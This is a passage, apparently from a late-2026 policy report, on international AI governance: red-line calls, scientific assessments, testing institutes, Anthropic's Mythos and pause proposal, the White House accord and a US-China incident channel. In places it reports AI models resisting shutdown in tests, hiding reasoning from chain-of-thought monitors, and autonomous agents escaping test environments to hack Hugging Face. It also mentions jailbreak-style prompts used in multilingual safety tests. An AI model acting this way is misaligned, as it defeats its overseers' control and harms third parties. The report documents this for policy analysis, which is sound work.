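But safety researchers had been testing models since 2023 for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term the ministers used, and both texts may draw on that work. China did not sign the ministers' statement, so the text that most resembles the Beijing red lines lacks the Chinese support that made the dialogues unusual.

Chinese leaders have since used similar language. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that President Xi, visiting Washington in September 2026, said that AI must stay under human control. Human control was also a theme of the Shanghai statement, but the idea is too common for the resemblance to prove much.

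### A deadline for red lines

In September 2025 a much larger group took up the idea of red lines in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists supporters including Nobel Prize winners, former heads of state, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The organisers postponed the hardest part by leaving governments to negotiate the specific lines, but this helped them attract many signatories.

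With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel, but neither agreed to slow anything down, according to SCSP. The next meeting of the UN's dialogue on AI governance is in May 2027, after the deadline.

The deadline was probably too short, since the nuclear test ban of 1963 took years to negotiate even though nuclear explosions are easy to define. But it makes the result easy to judge. Without a deadline, supporters could have counted every later summit or expert meeting as progress towards an agreement.

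A month after the call for red lines, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed within weeks, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

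Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, and others complained that the statement did not explain how a ban would work or how difficult it would be. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. There are precedents for both views. Pauling's 1958 petition against nuclear tests left the details of a treaty to diplomats, who eventually negotiated one. The gene-splicing letter of 1974 was specific and got results within months. Nobody can say as precisely which training run would produce superintelligence, so a general statement may be the most such a varied group can agree on.

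Unlike the treaties Finke reviewed, the statement includes conditions for ending the ban, but somebody would have to decide when they had been met. Scientists are unlikely to agree on when consensus was reached, and opponents of AI could keep the ban in place by disputing that it had been. An official assessment of the science could help with that decision.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

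The governments at Bletchley Park supported such an assessment. Britain commissioned it and appointed Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules. The chair chooses the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. Each country invited to Bletchley Park could nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree on a point, the chair decides, and a member who still disagrees can have that view recorded in a footnote or appendix. The Irish representative used this right in 2024 to object that the interim report was "excessively negative".

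More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The combined draft then went to the advisory panel of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers could therefore comment on an assessment of their own products, although the writers decided which comments to accept.

The rules forbid policy recommendations. Pouget and colleagues explain that such neutrality protects an assessment's scientific credibility and keeps it out of international politics. A Chinese and a British expert may agree that a model can help with cyberattacks while their governments disagree completely about how to respond.

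Bengio's other activities make this neutrality harder to defend. He signed the pause letter and the call for red lines, and he has argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. He makes such arguments as an individual researcher, but a sceptical official may not separate them from the report. The panel of government nominees offers some protection, since its members can object publicly if he uses the report to promote his own views.

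For the second edition, Bengio and his team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to focus on emerging risks, meaning those that arise with the most capable general-purpose models. They also added specific scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Because AI was developing too fast for an annual report, they had begun publishing interim updates in October 2025.

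The second edition also lost the support of the American government, which is missing from the list of countries and organisations with nominees on the panel. It was still published because no government has a veto, but that independence also means that governments have not committed themselves to the findings.

Pouget and colleagues identified other weaknesses in the interim report, most of them due to its design. It covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI. Most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. The writers also had to rely on published work, even though AI companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves.

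### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations created a panel with far broader membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to it. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that China, Russia and the European countries voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes two members from the United States, because members do not represent their governments.

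States had argued over how independent the panel should be. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more influence over who joined, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is closer to the International AI Safety Report than to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

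| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and social effects of AI | Climate change |
| Who controls the wording | The chair | The 40 members | Government representatives approve the summary line by line |
| Time between reports | About a year | About a year | Five to seven years |

In 2024 Pouget and colleagues advised the UN to follow the IPCC's model and to have a separate group of scientists report quickly on advanced AI. Under the IPCC's model governments help write the summary, which makes it harder for them to ignore afterwards. The UN instead created a second body led by scientists. This allowed the new body to publish within five months, but governments are no more responsible for its conclusions than for those of the first.

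The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. It warns that most countries cannot assess the most capable models themselves. Like the International AI Safety Report, it describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers.

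That shared phrase is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because Bengio helped lead both assessments. He co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts at a July meeting thought international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because of these two assessments. An assessment led by different people would better test whether the conclusions hold up.

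Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They note that the report gives catastrophic risk more attention than the harms of existing systems, much as some of the panel's best-known members do in their own research. They object that the panel never explained how it chose its priorities, so readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who sat on the panel. They do not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

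They also found that the report presents a broad consensus without showing where the 40 members disagreed, although its mandate is to document disagreements. The report warns that developers often assess their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel discloses its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund), but not the amounts they gave or its members' financial interests. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is unlikely to stem from hostility to it.

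The panel could fairly easily address their criticisms by publishing its members' interests, explaining how it selects topics and recording minority views, as the British rules already require for the International AI Safety Report. It has time to do so before its first full report in 2027.

The panel makes no policy recommendations either. Bengio said that making them would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Drawing conclusions was left to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report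 that the dialogue's mandate allows for only one more meeting.

The two assessments have kept AI risk on the official agenda and given countries without testing laboratories something to work from. There is no sign yet that either has led a government to commit to a specific international measure. In Haas's theory, expert influence lasts when experts get permanent positions inside governments, and writing an annual report does not give them one.

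### Government institutes and access to models

Some experts did get such positions. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Britain and the United States announced institutes for testing advanced AI, and other governments followed. In November 2024, institutes and officials from nine countries and the EU formed an international network in San Francisco. China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

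One of its joint exercises tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore's institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Some prompts were requests for help with crime or privacy violations, and others were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules.

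The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. A government that tested a model only in English and relied on AI grading could therefore misjudge the model's safety elsewhere.

This work resembles the seismologists' exercises of the 1980s, in which experts practised exchanging data long before there was a treaty to verify. The AI work was also politically easy, because the models were openly available and the results exposed no military secrets. Institutes need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

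American companies have mostly given that cooperation voluntarily. The US government's testing centre made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The following month President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release and rules out compulsory licensing. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' goodwill, and the leading companies are in another country.

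In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving the British institute their unreleased models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) summarises the administration's argument that American models should be checked first in the United States. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

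The administration reversed its decision about two weeks later. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign that the administration was softening its position on international safety work. It is not clear why officials changed their minds. A public letter from about 400 scientists on containing AI systems cannot have been the reason, because it appeared on 13 October, two days after the news of the reversal.

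The episode was short, but it showed that one government could interrupt another's safety testing just by asking companies to stop. A written agreement between Washington and London on access would make that harder. It could specify which models the British institute may see, how long before release it may see them, and how it must protect what it learns.

### A warning about readable reasoning

Outside testers would learn less from early access if they could no longer follow how a model reaches its decisions. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this could happen.

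Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer. On hard problems a model may need this text as a form of memory, so a person or another program can sometimes read it and notice, for example, that the model plans to cheat on a test. However, a model can leave steps out or give reasons that did not influence its answer.

The researchers feared that developers could accidentally lose even this partial view. A developer who rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable may teach it to keep its real reasoning out of the text. Longer training that rewards only correct answers could lead a model to write in a shorthand nobody understands. Some new designs might not reason in words at all.

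They wanted developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning was, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They did not ask anyone to pause. Any company could take these steps alone without giving up much. Giving up a more efficient design to keep the reasoning readable would be a bigger sacrifice, particularly if a competitor did not do the same, so this could be a subject for an agreement between companies or governments.

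The concern was justified. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. According to the institute, other ways of monitoring AI cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

This does not prove that developers ignored the warning, because more capable models may simply need to write less down. But measuring the problem will not be enough to solve it. Developers would also have to set a minimum level of readability and decide what to do when a model falls below it.

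## The AI record: the warnings of 2026 and the responses to them

Few of the scientists who signed the early letters about AI could stop a training run. In 2026 the companies that train frontier models began to issue their own warnings, and governments had to decide how much to believe firms that were also selling the technology.

### Mythos and its restricted release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated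 tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It described only flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many of the unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let Anthropic prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details now.

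The team that repaired DNA-screening software in 2025 had also waited to publish until fixes were made, but it had to tell only a few companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks, and that people could no longer patch them as fast as the model found them.

Anthropic asked little of governments in April. It offered to help officials assess the risks and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. It also wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, this combination is risky because it shows rivals what is possible while encouraging the United States to stay ahead of them.

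The US government went further than Anthropic had asked. In May it was considering a mandatory review of AI models before their release, and Tom's Hardware noted reports that Mythos had prompted this. The order President Trump signed in June made early access voluntary instead. But officials restricted several new models that summer with few rules or explanations, according to Nolan. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

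The April findings are the most likely cause, though politics may have played a part. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. But a grudge against Anthropic would not explain the restrictions on OpenAI, whereas concern about hacking would. The July breaches cannot have been the original reason, because the administration was already considering compulsory reviews two months earlier. The effect of the April findings reached the level of implementation, but only within the United States, and Anthropic had not requested the restrictions on new models.

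### Anthropic's proposal for a verifiable pause

Anthropic's next warning, on 4 June, was a forecast. *When AI builds itself* argues that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

Most of the evidence came from inside Anthropic. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code, not its quality. In one test, models had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would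 need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The evidence on research judgement was weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and had models propose a next step. A separate Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Outsiders cannot easily check these results without the company's records.

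Anthropic did not call for an immediate pause. It said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and Anthropic set out what a meaningful pause would require:

- Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.
- They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

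Finke found that earlier treaties did not specify a goal that would end them, but Anthropic included this on its list. The company was less sure about how to check compliance. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer who cheated could take the lead. Anthropic promised to work on the problem and said it expected to slow down or pause if reliable checks existed and other leading developers verifiably did the same.

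This promise requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody invents the checks. The company had already argued that pausing alone would accomplish much less, because it would mainly change who was leading.

The proposal's timing also made people suspicious. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering three days earlier, and that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out the timing. When a company says its product may soon build its own successors, it is also telling investors how powerful the product is. But investors might not welcome a proposal to limit the company's growth, so the timing does not establish the motive.

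The Chinese university's article also says that Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause, but Anthropic had asked for the means to do so. The mistake is easy to make, but it could damage relations between rivals, because a request from the leading company to stop now would look like an attempt to keep the others behind.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), thought Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path. He suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Anthropic was using its best model for that research, which would increase its advantage. Howard's rule would probably not hold back the frontier for long, because other companies could use the best model to build better ones. But Howard did not want to slow AI down, and his complaint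 about unequal power does not depend on the rule he proposed.

The Future of Life Institute responded by pointing to its own 2023 call for a pause, which the companies had not heeded. No government adopted the June proposal, but it drew attention and gave AI companies a position that many of their employees endorsed the following month.

### The breaches of July

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

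The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The first alert therefore came from the victim, and a government that relied on developers to report accidents would have heard nothing from OpenAI during those days.

Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. OpenAI also deactivated the research model and barred its researchers from using it. These steps moved the response from attention to implementation, at least within one company.

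Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told Forlini (2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*) that OpenAI should share far more about the incident so that others could learn from it. Within about two weeks, OpenAI published a further account of how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had written its own safety policy and also judged whether it applied. The company had pledged to pause development at the policy's "critical" level, but it did not confirm whether the episode had reached that level. Several outside experts thought the episode might have.

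Months before the breach, OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the report is correct, OpenAI took the danger seriously only after its agents had attacked somebody.

Gottheimer wrote in August that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. In September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

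The White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) placed the meeting in the context of the incidents. The government had been working on such reviews since the spring, so the incidents were not the only reason for the meeting, though they may well have made it more urgent.

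The result was a voluntary framework that the White House decided not to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other large companies had reviewed the draft, but a start-up that had not seen it could not prepare for the tests. Critics of AI regulation often warn that rules will protect the largest firms, and secrecy makes that more likely. Secrecy also prevents other governments from copying the framework or judging whether it would have caught the failure at OpenAI.

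### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' statement of 28 July came a week after OpenAI's admission. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

They had a practical reason to turn to the government, because rival companies that agreed among themselves to hold back their products might break competition law. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, mentioned antitrust rules as one obstacle in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*.

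Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so it was less of an employee revolt than it may appear. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Two nonprofit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

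On the first evening, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These figures rely on LinkedIn for the number of employees. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Almost a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names from the public list. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

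The signatories disagreed about how urgent a slowdown was and whether it would help. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis.

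They also differed on who should be in charge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because of the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems.

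Alex Zhao of OpenAI considered an arms race with China a much larger threat than competition between American companies. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate on safety.

The signatories all believed that automated research could get out of control, but they agreed on little about the remedy beyond the need to prepare one. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many important signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately.

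The vagueness also made the request of July 2026 harder to grant. An American official who wanted to grant it would first have had to decide which tools to build, who should pay for them, and which countries to invite. In 1974, by contrast, Berg's group had asked for a named committee and a meeting early the next year, so anyone could tell whether officials had agreed.

The companies also disagreed in public about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison describes an open letter supporting such models that appeared the same month without Anthropic's signature. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but stressed the danger that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than American ones. An agreement on pacing would have to address open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

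Members of Congress and state legislators adopted the language of pacing within weeks, but the Trump administration did not promise the international effort that the signatories wanted. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, which the statement had been careful not to request, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### What company leaders promised in September

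In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On the same day OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It had released GPT-6 Astra a few days earlier. Two days after Pachocki's warning, it announced that a more powerful model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes all of these events.

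Critics inside and outside the companies noticed the contrast. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed that AI might kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, but believed Anthropic was trying its best. The New York assemblyman Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

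By 14 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated them as a proposal for a slowdown. State legislators had asked the laboratories on 3 September to negotiate a framework for pacing. That request may not have prompted the commitments, because the companies had already endorsed the principle in July and their own scientists were also pressing them.

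The commitments did not settle how a slowdown would work. Two weeks later Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns, and Altman explained the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". That counts as implementation, but only OpenAI knows which models it would otherwise have trained. Because rivals in the United States or China cannot check this, they have little reason to do the same.

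### The calls at the United Nations

World leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. The Future of Life Institute summarised the week in a statement on 24 September.

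António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. His use of "pacing" suggests that diplomats had adopted language from the employees' statement, as American legislators had. It does not show that the employees persuaded him, since he was already calling for limits on AI weapons and had his own scientific panel to advise him. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

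The following day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. It was unusual for the company that had lost control of its agents to appear beside the company those agents had attacked. The executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were more concrete than the July statement, and a government could start on any of them without first agreeing to limit AI development.

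AI was now on the official agenda, and the 22 countries had promised that it would stay under human control, but a country can make that promise without changing anything it does. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, whose president had just refused to join in. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to require licences, impose legal liability, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. Of these measures, only market exclusion could let smaller countries put pressure on foreign developers, and only if enough of them acted together to matter commercially.

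### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to four voluntary steps, including internal controls on their models, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he planned a board of about ten people to oversee the companies, and that he had told government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American texts since then, the phrase therefore covers ordinary chatbots as well as the far more powerful systems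 that the scientists call superintelligence in their letters.

The accord's contents suggest that the July breaches influenced it more than the employees' statement did. Duball reports that the companies promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, a promise that closely matches the July breaches. The published steps do not include pacing or any international effort, which the employees had asked for two months earlier.

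Public opinion would have given the president reasons to want an agreement even if no researcher had issued a warning. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Much of it concerned data centres, which many communities oppose, and the executives agreed to give more support to local schools or reduce energy costs.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord a start, and its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The accord reached the level of commitment, but it will lower the risk only if the auditors can see enough to find problems and somebody acts on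 their reports.

Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to have greater effects than the industrial revolution. Congress was at an impasse in any case. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had made its earlier AI proposals obsolete.

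### The October letter on containment

Two weeks after the accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary promises were not enough. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their letter of 13 October concerned AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) sets out the main requests:

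- An international body should set containment standards for the whole industry.
- It should keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make the registry public.
- Developers should at first isolate advanced models from outside networks, under independent oversight.

The scientists wanted organisations to adopt strict containment immediately while governments worked on formal rules. Biologists had similarly moved from voluntary containment to binding rules after 1975. But the biologists at Asilomar were setting rules for their own laboratories, whereas most of the systems that worried the scientists of 2026 belonged to companies.

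Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. He may be right about the incidents, since better barriers might have stopped them. But that is an argument for containment standards, which exist to prevent engineering failures. It is a stronger objection to pacing, because a company that can fix its test environment has less reason to delay its next model.

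Four days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. European law can bind companies that sell in Europe, but it does not create the international body or the shared registry that the scientists want. So far, the letter has only drawn attention. It is less than two months old, and its requests are specific enough that anyone can check whether governments meet them.

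### Commercial interest and rivalry with China

The warnings that came with evidence of hacking got further than those about the pace of development.

| Warning or call | Main request | Main response | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos disclosure, April | Help with repairing software | Repairs; American restrictions on new models | Implementation |
| Anthropic's proposal, June | A verifiable way to slow or pause | Support within AI companies | Attention |
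| July breaches | Fuller disclosure and stronger controls | Changes at OpenAI; the White House accord | Commitment by six companies; some implementation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | American support for international tools | Support from companies and legislators | Official agenda |
| Calls at the UN, September | Human control, common tests and disclosure | Declaration by 22 countries | Official agenda; commitment to a principle |
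| Containment letter, October | International standards and a registry | No new body | Attention |

Commercial interest helps explain why the American measures were voluntary. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI in the summer of 2026, so a sudden slowdown could have hurt many voters as well as the companies. OpenAI had opposed compulsory audits in the states but accepted voluntary ones at the White House. A company can consistently support audits and oppose legal penalties, but the signatories gave up little under the agreement.

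It is harder to argue that commercial interest produced the warnings. The breaches embarrassed OpenAI and led to a class-action lawsuit, and a company would be unlikely to break into Hugging Face to advertise its models. It is easier to suspect a commercial motive behind Anthropic's June proposal. Governments could reduce this problem by asking independent testers to repeat the company's measurements instead of trying to guess its motives.

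Rivalry with China made the US government more interested in controlling access to powerful models and less in slowing their development. Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The United States and China had agreed only the week before to set up an incident channel, but Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump as saying of cooperation, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

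Bessent objected on different grounds, predicting that China would not pause. Nobody can test that prediction safely without a way to verify whether China has paused. The employees had asked the government to help develop tools for this, which would be at least as useful to officials who distrust Beijing as to those who hope for a treaty.

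## Official texts: channels for reporting serious incidents

Two rivals can agree to warn each other when something goes wrong even if neither can check whether the other has paused. The United States and China promised in September 2026 to set up an incident channel for AI. They have published very little about how it will work. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear war, reactor accidents and epidemics, and the results are documented.

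### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China meeting on AI risk took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

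In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an analysis in the newsletter AI Safety in China, attributes this to the Geneva meeting. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think the two governments each wanted the policy for their own reasons and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

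MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption of talks to Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026. Five weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which fits the worry that criminals would soon have a model like Mythos.

The warnings had reached Chinese experts too. As Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, published an essay that cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing AI risks had become a global issue. The essay is good evidence that research was part of the Chinese debate, but weaker evidence that research changed the government's position, since a think tank may cite whatever supports a decision that leaders have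 already made.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but he didn't put a specific proposal to Chinese officials until 20 September, in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that, under the proposal, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept the discussion away from chip export controls, which had helped derail the Geneva meeting.

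The idea predates the July breaches by OpenAI's agents, though they may have made the proposal more urgent. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested ways to communicate about AI incidents and warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

### Two versions of one agreement

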